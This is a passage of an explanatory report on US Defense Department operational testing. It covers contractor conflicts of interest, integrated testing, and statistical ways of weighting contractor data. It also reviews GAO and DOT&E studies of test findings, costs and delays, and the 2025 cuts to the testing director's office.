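Reading the soldiers' questions probably does not amount to conducting the test, but it could show the engineers what the testers were looking for and let them fix the program's weak answers overnight. If the company would also monitor and update the program during a war, it could argue that these fixes were ordinary support. The 1987 exception suits these engineers less well than it suits a mechanic, because repairing a radio changes only that radio, while updating the program changes what every soldier in the trial is using.

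The Director could address this by refusing to approve the test plan unless the company agreed to freeze the program, log any changes and restrict access to the questions. The law also requires the Director's opinion only on the items "actually tested", so if the company replaced the program a week after the trial, the Director's report would not cover the new version.

### Why a simulation cannot replace the test

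The 1989 law also defined what the Pentagon could count as an operational test before full production. In June of that year, GAO had testified that the Pentagon was not getting critical operational test results before production.

Under the law, an assessment does not count if it rests only on computer modeling, on simulation, or on an analysis of requirements, engineering proposals, design specifications or other information in program documents. The Army therefore could not meet the requirement by modeling how its radios would work as a network or by showing on paper that the design met the specification.

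Because of the word "exclusively", testers can still use a simulation alongside a field trial, for example to study an attack too large to stage. The law sets no minimum share of live testing, so the Director has to judge whether a plan includes enough.

The law separately defines operational testing as a field test, so a study combining a computer model with program documents should not qualify. A program office might argue that it does, because the study does not rest exclusively on either one.

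The exclusion applies only to the required test. Officials can still use models and documents to judge a weapon's prospects early in development, when changes are cheaper. In August 1990, GAO found that the laws governing the Director did not prohibit these early operational assessments.

### What the rules leave out

None of these rules stops a contractor from running developmental tests. Whether an independent evaluator may then use the results is a separate question.

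The ban on the contractor's employees is also narrow, applying only to the initial operational test of a major weapon program. Until 2011 it covered only conventional weapons designed for use in combat. The rules on advice and criteria, by contrast, apply to "a system" and are not expressly limited to major programs. The ban never covered live-fire tests, even when the same section of the law dealt with both, and the current live-fire guidelines published by govinfo contain no similar rule.

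The alternative pathway that Congress ordered in December 2025 may widen this gap, because the ban applies only to tests the law requires. If a program on that pathway chose to hold a field trial, the company could argue that its employees could help run it.

A company can also influence a test without taking part in it. Section 4171 does not prevent the manufacturer from training the soldiers beforehand, writing their manuals or suggesting scenarios to the program office. Its ban on the manufacturer's employees does not cover an engineer who left the company last month. The rules largely do not cover the indirect conflicts that worried the Senate subcommittee in 1989, because a firm that never worked on the radio may advise the Director on it even if the firm's biggest customer is the radio's manufacturer.

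The section sets no penalty for breaking the rules. The main safeguard is the Director, who can reject a test plan that gives the contractor too large a role or report to Congress that the test was inadequate.

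## When can independent evaluators use the contractor's data?

Independent evaluators can use a contractor's test data if they know what the contractor tested and how, can check the original records, and decided beforehand how much the data would count. The law limits what the contractor's employees may do during the required operational test, but evaluators may still learn from the contractor's earlier tests.

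The Pentagon encourages independent evaluators to use the contractor's data through **integrated testing**. The contractor, the program office and the operational testers plan tests together and share the data, but the evaluators reach their own conclusions.

### Shared tests, separate evaluations

Suppose a company has built a small missile to shoot down drones, and plans to fly drones past it to measure how far away its radar can track them. The Army's operational testers might ask for a soldier to operate the system instead of an engineer, and for some flights to take place at night. The company still gets its range measurements, and the testers learn whether a soldier can follow the drone on the screen.

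In its 2024 instruction, the Department of Defense defines integrated tests as contractor or developmental tests that also produce data for the operational evaluation. These tests must still serve their original purpose, so operational testers cannot, for example, turn a radar measurement into a mock battle.

The program manager sets up a planning team that includes the service operational test agency, future users and intelligence staff. If the program is on the oversight list of programs whose testing the Director monitors, someone from the Director's office joins too. The operational test agency and the Director's staff must then each analyze the data independently.

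### Combined testing in the Air Force

The Air Force adopted an early form of integrated testing in 1972. It had complained about the time and duplicated effort in testing the F-111, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flight-Test Transformation*. Under the new model, a combined test force, typically led by an Air Force officer, brought Air Force and contractor pilots and engineers together from the start of a program. Its work included developmental testing and the initial operational test.

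The Air Force's independent test center opened two years later and at first feared losing its autonomy under combined testing. The fear was reasonable, because the Air Force's previous independent testers had fared badly under the development command. Combined testing left the new center outside that command but required it to share aircraft, schedules and records with the people whose work it was judging.

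### The current rules

In its 2020 instruction on test and evaluation, the Pentagon told programs to integrate their tests whenever feasible. Evaluators could rely on integrated tests when advising on decisions such as low-rate production, where the law did not require a separate operational test. But integrated tests could not replace the initial operational test that the law requires before full production.

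The 2024 instruction replaced the earlier one's sections on operational testing. It directs testers to "maximize the use of" contractor and developmental tests but still requires dedicated operational tests. The initial operational test must cover any questions the integrated tests did not answer. A later Department of War instruction on cyber capabilities, issued under the Pentagon's new name, applies both documents.

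The services have their own approaches to integrated testing. A Department of the Air Force rule, which also covers the Space Force, describes testing as a continuum of integrated tests throughout a system's life. The Army's test policy dates from 2018, and a draft revision would add provisions on using models and shared data in integrated tests. The Navy told GAO that its existing process already supports integrated testing.

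Evaluators can rely on integrated tests most for business systems, such as software for managing pay or supplies. The Defense Acquisition University's *Defense Business Systems (DBS)* allows them to use mainly integrated tests instead of a dedicated operational test if a risk analysis supports this. The Director should approve the arrangement for programs on the oversight list. This guidance is hard to reconcile with the 2024 instruction, which requires an initial operational test before the full deployment of a business system.

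### What makes the data acceptable?

The two instructions' main requirements for outside data concern the weapon's configuration, the raw data, government observation, the realism of the conditions, and criteria fixed beforehand.

Evaluators need to know which version of a weapon produced the data. For example, Boeing had flown two prototypes of the Air Force's T-7A training jet for 548.5 hours by the end of fiscal year 2024. But the prototypes differ substantially from the aircraft the Air Force ordered, so the Director's office, DOT&E, will leave their data out of its final evaluation. DOT&E still planned to use developmental test data in an interim report before the decision on low-rate production, according to its fiscal year 2025 review, *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*. A lower standard makes sense for that report because it assesses only the aircraft's progress.

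A later change to the hardware or software can also make good data obsolete. The 2024 instruction therefore requires testers to review accepted data again if a change may have affected it. Colt's acceptance tests of the M16 would have failed a similar check because of the change in gunpowder.

Evaluators also need the raw data, because a success rate depends on which trials the company counted. Suppose the missile's maker reports 95 hits in 100 trials but started 112 and discarded 12 as invalid. If all 12 were misses, the true rate was about 85 percent. Evaluators need the records of the discarded trials to check whether they were misses.

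The instruction provides for a data authentication group to check that the data are complete and accurate and to investigate anomalies. Once the group has approved the data, nobody may alter them. If an automated testing tool supplies data for the operational evaluation, the operational test agency must validate the tool independently.

Getting the records can be difficult. The 2020 instruction gave the Director full and prompt access to test data, but to proprietary data only "when available", which depends largely on what the program office has negotiated with the company. Air Force officials told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. Army testers said they had to go through the program manager.

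Government observers can notice things that aren't in the records. An observer might see an engineer restart the missile launcher between shots, or realize that every drone approached from the same direction. The 2024 instruction directs operational test agencies to observe contractor tests and collect data from them.

Some questions require more realistic test conditions than others. A laboratory test may measure the effect of salt water on a connector as well as a field trial could, but it cannot show how often a tired soldier will hit a drone. The 2020 instruction requires the planning team to record the actual conditions under which each piece of data was collected and whether those conditions were operationally realistic.

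Finally, the evaluators should decide what they will accept before they see the results. Otherwise, someone could accept a contractor's good results and find reasons to reject the bad ones. The 2024 instruction requires the operational test agency to write its scoring criteria before collecting integrated test data. For programs on the oversight list, the Director's staff must decide whether they agree with the overall test concept, which includes those criteria. The written rule was stricter in the 2020 version, which required the Director to approve in writing any use of data from outside the approved operational test plan.

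A contractor's bad results usually deserve more attention than its good ones. If the missile misses drones in clear weather with an expert at the controls, it will probably miss them in combat too, but hits in those easy conditions are much weaker evidence that it will work in combat. Evaluators can use the misses to decide what to test next. They would underestimate the missile's success rate if they counted only the misses, so that estimate needs to include all the acceptable trials.

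### Combining 100 company trials with 20 field trials

Suppose the missile's maker reports 95 hits in 100 trials, and all the data pass the checks. The Army then runs an operational test in which soldiers hit 14 of 20 drones, or 70 percent. The Army requires a hit rate of 80 percent.

Pooling is the simplest way to combine the results, but the pooled figure mostly reflects the company's conditions because the company ran five-sixths of the trials. Pooling gives 109 hits in 120 trials, or 91 percent, so the missile appears to pass comfortably even though its hit rate in the field was 70 percent.

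Before pooling the trials, the evaluators should check whether both sets could plausibly have the same underlying hit rate, for example with **Fisher's exact test**. The company's trials had 5 misses and the field trials had 6. Imagine a bag of 120 balls, one for each trial, with 11 of them black for the misses. If the setting made no difference, the field test would be like drawing 20 balls from the bag at random.

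On average, such a draw would contain fewer than two black balls. The chance of drawing exactly *k* of them is

C(11, *k*) × C(109, 20 − *k*) / C(120, 20),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. Adding up the chances for every *k* from 6 to 11 gives about 0.003, or roughly 1 in 360.

This is the chance of seeing at least six field misses if the underlying rates were equal, not the chance that the rates are equal. The result is good evidence that the two settings differ, but it does not show why. The company may have reported honestly but tested in easier conditions.

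A less striking result would not prove that pooling was safe, because with only 20 field trials the evaluators could easily overlook a real gap. If the soldiers had missed only three drones, their hit rate would have been 85 percent, still ten points below the company's. But the same calculation would have given about 0.13, which is weak evidence of a difference.

### Giving the company's trials less weight

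Evaluators can give the company's trials partial weight. The 2024 instruction recommends **Bayesian methods**, which start with a range of possible answers and update it as data arrive.

A simple starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every hit rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before the tests. To calculate the posterior mean, which is the average estimate after the tests, the evaluators add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the data, then divide the hits by the total number of trials. The field data alone give 15 hits in 22 trials, or 0.68.

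The evaluators can then add the company's trials at a reduced weight. At a weight of one tenth, its 100 trials count as 10, with 9.5 hits and 0.5 misses. If *w* is the weight, the estimate is

(1 + 14 + 95*w*) / (2 + 20 + 100*w*).

| Weight of the company's trials | Hits counted | Trials counted | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 22 | 0.68 |
| One tenth | 24.5 | 32 | 0.77 |
| Full | 110 | 122 | 0.90 |

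The weight also affects how certain the evaluators appear to be. With the field data alone, the model gives a 95 percent probability that the hit rate lies between about 0.48 and 0.85. At full weight, that range narrows to about 0.84 to 0.95, so the evaluators would be much more confident in an answer that did not fit their own field test.

### Who should choose the weight?

The estimate reaches the Army's required 80 percent at a weight of about 0.17. Someone who saw the results before choosing the weight could turn a failure into a pass by using 0.18 instead of 0.10, and neither weight would look obviously unreasonable.

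The service operational test agency is well placed to propose a weight before the field test, based on how closely the company's equipment, operators and targets match those the Army expects in combat. The company and the program office should not choose the weight, because both have a stake in the result. For a program on the oversight list, the Director should review the agency's proposal. The company's engineers can supply evidence about how similar the trials were, but the independent evaluators should judge that evidence.

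The plan should also say what happens if the two sets of results conflict. For example, it could commit the agency to leaving out the company's trials if Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.01. The agency should report the field result separately either way, so readers can see how much the company's data changed the estimate. The Director's staff can use a different weight in their own analysis and explain the difference.

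Sometimes the evaluators can avoid choosing a single weight by analyzing each test condition separately. Suppose the company ran all its trials without jamming, while the Army ran ten with jamming and ten without. The soldiers hit all ten drones without jamming but only four of ten with it.

The company's data now look useful for the conditions they cover. The two sets of trials without jamming together produced 105 hits in 110 trials, or 95 percent. The company's data don't help estimate the hit rate under jamming, which is 40 percent. If the Army expects jamming in half of its engagements, the overall hit rate is about 68 percent. If the testers had trusted the company's data from the start, they could have used more of their 20 trials to study jamming.

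### The case for integration

One of the main arguments for integrated testing is that operational testers don't have to repeat trials the company has already done well, and can spend their limited time and ammunition on the remaining questions.

Integration can also reveal problems while they are cheap to fix. If a soldier tries the missile's controls during development, the company may be able to move a badly placed switch in an afternoon. After the factory has built 500 launchers, the same change could require refitting them all. Officials at the Air Force Test Center, which runs developmental tests, told GAO that testers had traditionally shared their findings only after someone signed the final report, so developers had to wait to fix problems that testers had already found.

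In its December 2025 report, GAO argued for involving testers much earlier. It compared Pentagon policies with the practices of leading companies, which design, test and revise their products in repeated cycles. The policies largely omitted these practices for major programs and for the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding weapons. These two routes account for most of the Pentagon's spending on new weapons.

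GAO also reviewed documents from eight programs. Officials from nearly half of the programs had not consulted testers when they wrote the acquisition strategy, the plan that shapes the contract. This helps explain why testers later struggle to get data. The T-7A's strategy, for example, did not describe timely access to Boeing's test data or its digital model of the aircraft.

GAO made 13 recommendations, calling for testers to help shape acquisition strategies, for repeated integrated tests, and for agreements to collect users' views throughout testing. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, about agreements to collect users' views, because it believed its policy already required enough collaboration with the fleet.

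All 13 recommendations were still open when GAO recorded the Pentagon's plans in March 2026. The Pentagon and the Air Force aimed to revise their test policies by the end of 2026. The Army aimed to finish by the end of 2027, as did the Navy for most of its changes. Revisions to the Pentagon's acquisition policies could take until January 2028.

GAO made a good case that the Pentagon's written policies differ from commercial practice. It did less to show how much time or money integrated testing would save, and it did not provide the estimate of costs and savings that the Pentagon requested. The Pentagon and the Navy complained that the draft unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO clarified that the delays had several causes, including technical problems discovered late.

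Early advice helps only if the program acts on it. The Air Force's operational testers followed the T-7A from its initial design and made 41 recommendations in five reports. In its review for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E found that 37 of them were still open.

### Digital twins

GAO also wanted testers to have access to **digital twins**, computer models that exchange data with a particular real system as it changes. Army testers already use digital models of their vehicle ranges to run many more trials than they could outdoors, including trials in weather that did not occur on the day of a test.

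A contractor's digital twin needs at least as much checking as its test data. If the missile's maker built the model from its 100 trials without jamming, the model may accurately predict another trial without jamming and still be wrong about how the missile performs when jammed. Evaluators who counted both the trials and the model's predictions would also be counting much of the same evidence twice.

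Under the 2024 instruction, the operational test agency is responsible for deciding whether a model is good enough for the operational evaluation. The agency has to define the conditions under which the model is valid, and the Pentagon requires a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in the model's results. The agency can use the field test to compare the model's predictions with what soldiers achieve.

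### The risk to independence

Evaluators who help plan the contractor's tests may find it harder to criticize them later. If an evaluator agreed in March that a trial was realistic enough, calling it inadequate in October means admitting a mistake. Working with the contractor's engineers for several years may also make the evaluator more willing to accept their explanations for a bad result. The evaluators might therefore assign the data review to someone who did not help plan the tests.

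Integration also gives the program office more influence over the evidence. The program manager sets up the planning team and pays for the tests, and under the 2020 instruction, the program's chief developmental tester leads the team. The independent evaluators can reach their own conclusions, but they may depend on others for much of the data.

Combining tests can also make problems easier to miss. The 2020 instruction allowed programs to test weapons during military exercises and called this efficient, but warned that it "inherently increases the risk that a significant problem will not be discovered". Commanders run exercises mainly to train their troops, and may not want to stop so that testers can repeat a failed shot. A company's engineering test has a similar limitation, because operational testers must work around the test's original purpose.

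The dedicated field test protects against these risks, but integration gives the program office a reason to shorten it. Suppose the Army cut the missile's field test from 20 trials to 10 because the company had already supplied so much data, and the soldiers again hit 70 percent of the drones. If the company's trials still counted at one tenth of their full weight, the estimated hit rate would rise from 0.77 to almost 0.80, only because the company's data would make up a larger share of the evidence.

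## What does independent testing find, and what does it cost?

Operational tests often reveal serious faults that earlier tests missed, and usually account for a small share of a weapon's cost. But the program office already knows about many of the faults, and the Pentagon often goes ahead with production anyway. It is also hard to say whether the extra tests the Director demands are worth the money, because no comparable group of weapons went without them.

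### New faults and known faults

*Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, part of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2015, reports how often operational testers found new problems in 75 tests of 66 programs. In 29 tests, they found at least one significant problem that was unknown before the test. In 19, they found only significant problems that were already known, and in the other 27 they found no significant problems.

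One of the new problems involved equipment that protects the CH-53E helicopter from heat-seeking missiles. Crews had to restart the equipment to clear certain faults. The manual gave the time for each step, but only a realistic test showed that the steps together could put the crew at risk for an extended time in combat. Many of the other new problems were equally hard to find in a laboratory. Of the 20 that affected suitability, seven came from poor reliability in the field and seven from training or documentation.

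However, most of the significant problems, including three-quarters of those that affected effectiveness, were known before operational testing. Some programs had decided to fix them later. In other cases, the operational test showed that a known fault was worse than people had thought. For example, a contractor's tests had revealed problems in the Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, but fixing them was a low priority until an operational test showed that the ship might fail to engage incoming cruise missiles.

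These figures come from an office whose job is to find faults. It may also have counted as new some faults that the contractor's engineers knew about but had not reported to the government. But it classed most of the faults as already known, which it would not have done if it were trying to exaggerate its discoveries.

### How often do weapons meet their reliability requirements?

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study that the Pentagon requested, brings together several sets of results from operational tests:

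| Systems tested | Period | Share that met reliability requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Major systems | 1985–1990 | 41% |
| Major systems | 1996–2000 | 20% |
| Major Army systems | 1997–2006 | About one-third |
| 52 systems on which the Director reported to Congress | 2006–2011 | 50% |

In another count in the study, only 30 percent of 170 systems since 1985 failed to demonstrate their required reliability. The counts cover different systems and periods, so they do not establish a precise trend. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) found in 2015 that about half of the systems under Pentagon oversight met their requirements, and it considered that share consistent over time.

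A program can enter its operational test expecting to fail, so a low pass rate does not prove that developmental tests missed anything. A better comparison uses the same system in both kinds of test. The National Research Council reports one, taken from unpublished work, for 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004. Each system had both kinds of test fairly close together, with the same measure of reliability. The council concluded that reliability estimates from operational tests tend to be considerably lower than those from late developmental tests.

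Army planners allow for this gap. In a typical planning curve that the National Research Council reproduces, a system reaches 90 hours between failures by the end of developmental testing. The planners expect 81 hours in the operational test, which is still above the requirement of 65. That 10 percent drop is an assumption, and the actual drop can be much larger.

### Why the same system does worse in the field

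Developmental tests use expert operators and leave out the enemy. They also often follow a script, so the operators know what will happen next. In these tests, some parts of the system may exist only as computer models, which may be why faults in the connections between systems often appear first in operational tests.

Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the council's panel an example involving a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still and used the base's electricity, and contractor technicians operated it. The turret accounted for 8 percent of the failure rate. In the operational test, military crews drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret accounted for 60.4 percent.

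The turret's share of failures rose from 8 percent in the developmental test to 60.4 percent in the operational test. If the rest of the vehicle failed equally often in both tests, the turret would have failed about 17 times as often in the operational test, and the whole vehicle about 2.3 times as often. Analysts can try to correct for this difference by giving more weight to the developmental trials that most resemble real missions, but doing so raised the turret's share to only 23.9 percent.

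Operational tests are short and use few vehicles or aircraft, so they are poor at finding metal fatigue and other problems that take years to develop. They also come late, when design changes are expensive and can introduce new faults. The council therefore wanted programs to find and fix the great majority of reliability problems before the operational test began.

In *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008), the Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the Secretary of Defense, tried to explain why so many weapons were failing. About half of programs were not rated both effective and suitable after their initial operational test, according to *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008), a briefing by a Pentagon testing official.

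The board mainly blamed changes in the 1990s. The Pentagon had cut its acquisition staff, and most development contracts no longer included a strong program for finding and fixing reliability problems. The Army made government developmental testing optional for each program, while the Air Force increasingly let contractors run and control these tests. The government sometimes had limited access to the contractors' data.

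This history somewhat supports involving the government in early testing, but weapons also became more complex over the same period, and both government and industry lost experienced engineers. The board warned that "no amount of testing" would make up for a program that neglected reliability from the start.

### GAO's study of 13 weapons

GAO's 1997 review examined how the Director's office had changed the tests of 13 weapons. The auditors chose expensive systems from the Army, Navy and Air Force at different stages of development. They included only systems that both the Director's office and the lead service test agency said the office had affected. They interviewed 12 of the office's staff and 27 people from the service test agencies, and checked their accounts against documents where possible.

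The changes fell into five groups, with most weapons appearing in more than one:

| What the Director's office brought about | Weapons affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | 8 | A second round of tests for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an antiarmor cluster bomb |
| More realistic testing | 9 | Typical aircrews, instead of crews from engineering tests, for an upgraded AWACS radar plane |
| Better data or analysis | 7 | Military staff, instead of the contractor, extracting the AWACS test data |
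| A different conclusion from the service's | 5 | A finding that the M1A2 tank was unsuitable |
| Further tests after the production decision | 6 | More airdrop tests for the C-17 transport |

The Javelin, an antitank missile that soldiers carry, is the best example of a realistic test finding a fault. The Army had made more than 50 design changes since the missile's operational test in 1993, but thought technical tests were enough to show it was still fit for combat. The Director insisted on another operational test before full production and required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some of those missiles then failed to leave the launch tube when the gunner pulled the trigger. The Army traced the failures to a badly designed pin and wiring harness, which it redesigned.

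More testing can also make a weapon look better. The Director insisted that the Army compare its new Longbow Apache helicopter directly with the older Apache. In the trials, the new model was about eight times as survivable and had no friendly-fire incidents, compared with 34 for the old one. The trials also showed that Longbows without the new radar were vulnerable to enemy air defenses, which raised the question of how many of each version to buy.

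GAO concluded that the office made tests more thorough and realistic. The services' testers often disagreed with the Director about how much testing was necessary, but nearly all supported having an independent office. Some said its backing made it easier to take positions that were unpopular with the people buying the weapon.

The study cannot show what the office achieves on average, because GAO picked weapons on which the office had made a difference. The law also required the office to oversee major programs, and at one point the office had added about one in eight of the programs on its list at its own discretion. Programs with more oversight might therefore have more problems simply because they were larger or riskier.

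GAO also said that its method could not show whether the extra tests were necessary or worth the money. The method could not measure deterrence either. If a contractor strengthens a missile's wiring because it expects soldiers to carry the missile through a field test, the testers will not find a wiring fault to record.

The auditors saw several weaknesses in the arrangement:

- **Later tests:** The services disputed the Director's authority over tests held after the full production decision. The Director also did not have to send Congress a detailed report on whether promised repairs had worked.
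- **Workload:** The number of authorized staff for operational testing fell from 48 in fiscal year 1990 to 41 in 1997, while the number of programs they oversaw rose from 186 to 219.
- **Planning teams:** The Director's staff had started joining teams that program managers used to reach agreement early. One staff member described being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people.
- **Combined tests:** The Director had no direct oversight of developmental tests, so using them to replace operational tests would reduce the office's influence.

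GAO recommended that the Director approve the later tests and report on whether the repairs had worked. The Pentagon partly agreed, but thought the annual report was enough for many systems.

### Production after a bad report

The M1A2 tank, the Joint STARS surveillance aircraft and the C-17 all went into full production even though the Director had reported that they had not been shown to be both effective and suitable.

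The M1A2 tank's turret sometimes moved without a command, and its machine gun could fire by accident, but Army testers still judged the tank suitable. The Director's warning did not stop production, but it led the Secretary of Defense to require more tests, which the Army had called unnecessary. The same kinds of problem appeared again in 1995. After further design changes, testers found in 1996 that the Army had fixed the safety problems.

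Joint STARS, which uses radar to track vehicles on the ground, met only 18 of 71 performance criteria, and the other 53 needed more testing. The Air Force and the Director also disagreed about how to report what the aircraft saw over Bosnia. When hills blocked the radar's view, the Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report", although the crew could not see anything.

When C-17s flew in close formation, the turbulence behind them could make paratroopers' parachutes swing or collapse. The Air Force had wanted to leave airdrops until after the production decision, but the Director insisted on testing them first. To keep the paratroopers safe, the aircraft had to fly 5.5 minutes apart, so a brigade airdrop would take two and a half hours, while the Army was considering a requirement of about 30 minutes.

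Such decisions can be reasonable, since a C-17 that cannot drop a brigade quickly can still carry cargo. They were also common. The Director judged 30 percent of the 52 systems evaluated from 2006 to 2011 unsuitable, and the Pentagon canceled none of the 52.

After a 2002 operational test showed that the Patriot PAC-3 air defense system did not meet all its key requirements, the Pentagon put off the decision on full production but kept buying missiles. During the invasion of Iraq the next year, Patriot units performed well against simple ballistic missiles, as expected from the test, but also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen.

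### Does testing cause delay?

The Patriot case comes from DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), in which the Director's office studied why weapons were late. It started with the 320 programs on its oversight list and selected 115 that had a delay of about six months or more and a full production decision after 2000, leaving out a few classified cases. The delays lasted up to 15 years, and most had more than one cause:

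| Cause that contributed to the delay | Programs | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance problems that tests revealed | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problems in running the tests | 26 | 23% |

The last row covers delays that testing itself caused, for example because a ship or target was unavailable. All 26 programs with such delays also had at least one other cause of delay. The Navy was affected most, with such delays in 16 of its 43 programs, partly because its tests need working ships and crews.

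Of the 87 programs with performance problems, 38 had them only in developmental tests, 17 only in operational tests, and 32 in both. DOT&E argued that the faults, not the tests, caused the delays in these cases. That is fair if the faults would have mattered in combat, but a program manager who thinks DOT&E's standard is too strict could reasonably blame the tests.

The study has other limits. DOT&E was defending its own work, and it did not measure how much of each delay each cause produced. A program that lost three years to a funding cut and one month to a missing test target would count once under each cause. DOT&E also studied only late programs, so it could not show how often programs with similar problems finished on time.

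In 2011 the Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned a separate, independent review after program offices complained about testers. The reviewers found no significant evidence that testers typically caused unplanned requirements, costs or delays.

### What do the tests cost?

Operational testing adds about 1 percent to the cost of acquiring a weapon, according to a 2011 DOT&E assessment of 78 programs, cited in GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). But programs pay for it late in development, when they may have little money left.

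For its 2015 study, GAO looked at disputes between the Director and the programs. It asked service officials which of the 454 programs under oversight in fiscal years 2010 to 2014 had significant disputes over operational testing. They named 42, or about 9 percent. GAO then studied ten of the most serious and found that the Director had valid concerns in all ten. Only three involved considerable costs or delays:

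- **DDG-51 Flight III destroyer:** The Director wanted to fire missiles at an unmanned ship carrying the destroyer's new radar and Aegis combat system, because doing this with a crew aboard would be too dangerous. The Navy preferred to combine more limited tests with computer models. The unmanned ship would add an estimated $320 million to $470 million, although the Navy might recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment.
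- **F-35 fighter:** The Pentagon's test ranges could not imitate the latest enemy air defenses. After a separate study agreed with the Director, the Secretary provided about $491 million to improve them. The money came from outside the F-35 program, and the improvements would also help test other systems.
- **CVN 78 aircraft carrier:** The Director wanted the Navy to set off an underwater explosion near the ship before its first deployment, to find out what would break. This could delay deployment by one to six months. The Navy first proposed testing the next carrier instead, which would have put off the test by five to seven years, and later offered to test CVN 78 after it deployed.

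The destroyer and carrier disputes were still unresolved when GAO published its study in June 2015. The testing gap in the destroyer dispute dates back to at least 1983, when GAO complained that the Navy could not test Aegis against a realistic supersonic missile.

The other seven disputes had smaller effects. For an armored vehicle that lays bridges, the Army proposed an operational test in which soldiers would put down and pick up the bridge 36 times. The Director's office calculated that the test needed at least 65 repetitions, and the Army agreed to 66. The Marine Corps blamed the Director's new standards for part of a 12-month delay and a $2 million cost increase on a combat helmet. The Director's office blamed much of the delay on a manufacturing change that had weakened the helmet.

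POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) welcomes these findings and argues that GAO debunked the claim that operational testing causes gridlock. GAO's evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because GAO relied on officials' opinions of which disputes were significant and examined only ten in depth. Looking at disputes would also miss cases where a program office quietly accepted an expensive test it considered unnecessary.

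Service officials also complained about how long it took to get a test plan approved. Some said the Director's staff had agreed to plans that more senior people in the office then rejected. From fiscal year 2010 to 2014, the office approved 620 test documents and formally disapproved only 14, some because the weapon was not ready for its test. Those totals do not show how long each approval took, and the Pentagon was still looking for ways to make testing faster when it commissioned the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024).

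## How independent has the office remained?

The Director has kept almost all the legal powers that Congress granted from 1983 onward, but in 2025 the Secretary of Defense removed most of the staff who helped exercise them. In the summer of 2026 the office also took its annual reports off its public web pages. Earlier opponents tried and failed to abolish the office by changing the law.

### The 1995 attempt at repeal

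In 1995 the House National Security Committee recommended repealing the section of Title 10 that establishes the Director. The repeal was part of the House's plans for the annual defense bill.

The Senate objected in August by unanimously passing a resolution by Roth and Pryor supporting the office. The resolution appears as section 242 of the Senate's version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *HR 1530*. In December the two senators learned that the committee reconciling the House and Senate versions was still considering repeal.

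Roth replied in the Congressional Record (1995) for December 6 that he understood the proposal came from an effort to streamline the Pentagon's bureaucracy, which he supported. But he argued that someone would still have to approve realistic tests, and that closing the office, already one of the smallest in the Pentagon, would save only a handful of posts. He cited former Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, who had said after the 1991 Gulf War that independent test oversight "saved more lives" than perhaps any other initiative. Roth said he would urge senators to vote against the whole bill if the repeal stayed in it.

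The repeal never became law. *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, a Responsible Statecraft article critical of the Pentagon, attributes the attempt to the weapons industry's allies in Congress. Roth's explanation deserves some weight because he opposed the repeal and had little reason to excuse its backers, but the two accounts can both be true.

A milder proposal in a draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2015 also failed. It would have required the office to make sure its work did not unnecessarily delay programs or raise their costs.

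### Programs that take another route

A military service can avoid much of the Director's oversight without any change in the law, because the strictest testing rules apply only to major programs and many of them don't cover the middle tier of acquisition. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more middle tier programs. Yet in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), an account of a GAO review.

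If the Army had bought its imaginary radio through the middle tier, it could have given the radios to soldiers without waiting for the Director's report. The Director could have put the radio on the oversight list, but someone in the office would have needed time to follow it. Without that oversight, the Army's own testers might still have run a field trial, but nobody outside the Army would have approved the plan.

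The Director's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO there was a risk that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The low share of programs on the list is weak evidence that any service has done this, because the middle tier exists to save time and some of the programs may not need the Director's attention. GAO nevertheless suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle tier and classified programs.

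The alternative pathway that Congress ordered in December 2025 is a more direct exemption, because it removes the mandatory initial operational test altogether.

### Hegseth's order

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganization of the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Hegseth argued that these did not help the department deploy the best systems quickly. He ordered the following changes:

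- **Staff:** The office would keep 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel. Other civilians would receive layoff notices within seven days and go on paid or other approved leave, while those employed by the services would return to them.
- **Leadership:** All the office's senior executives would go on leave immediately, and the new structure would have room for only one.
- **Contractors:** Contracting officers would end all contractor staff support within seven days. After 60 days the office could ask for some of it back, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.
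- **Acting head:** Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, would perform the Director's duties.

Hegseth claimed that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Even at $250,000 each, the 96 civilian positions he eliminated would account for only $24 million of that, so most of the saving had to come from contracts and other spending. The office had long bought much of its expertise from outside, so counting only its employees understates what it lost.

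Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in their August 2026 letter, published by Warren's office, that the Pentagon had still not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts. A year earlier, the Pentagon had told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, took part in the internal review. Without the review, Congress cannot tell which functions Hegseth considered redundant or how he calculated the saving.

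One argument for a smaller office is that in 1997 it oversaw 219 programs, more than it does now, with 41 authorized staff for operational testing. But at that time the office could draw on the Institute for Defense Analyses for much of the technical work, and Hegseth cut both staff and outside support.

### How large was the office before the cuts?

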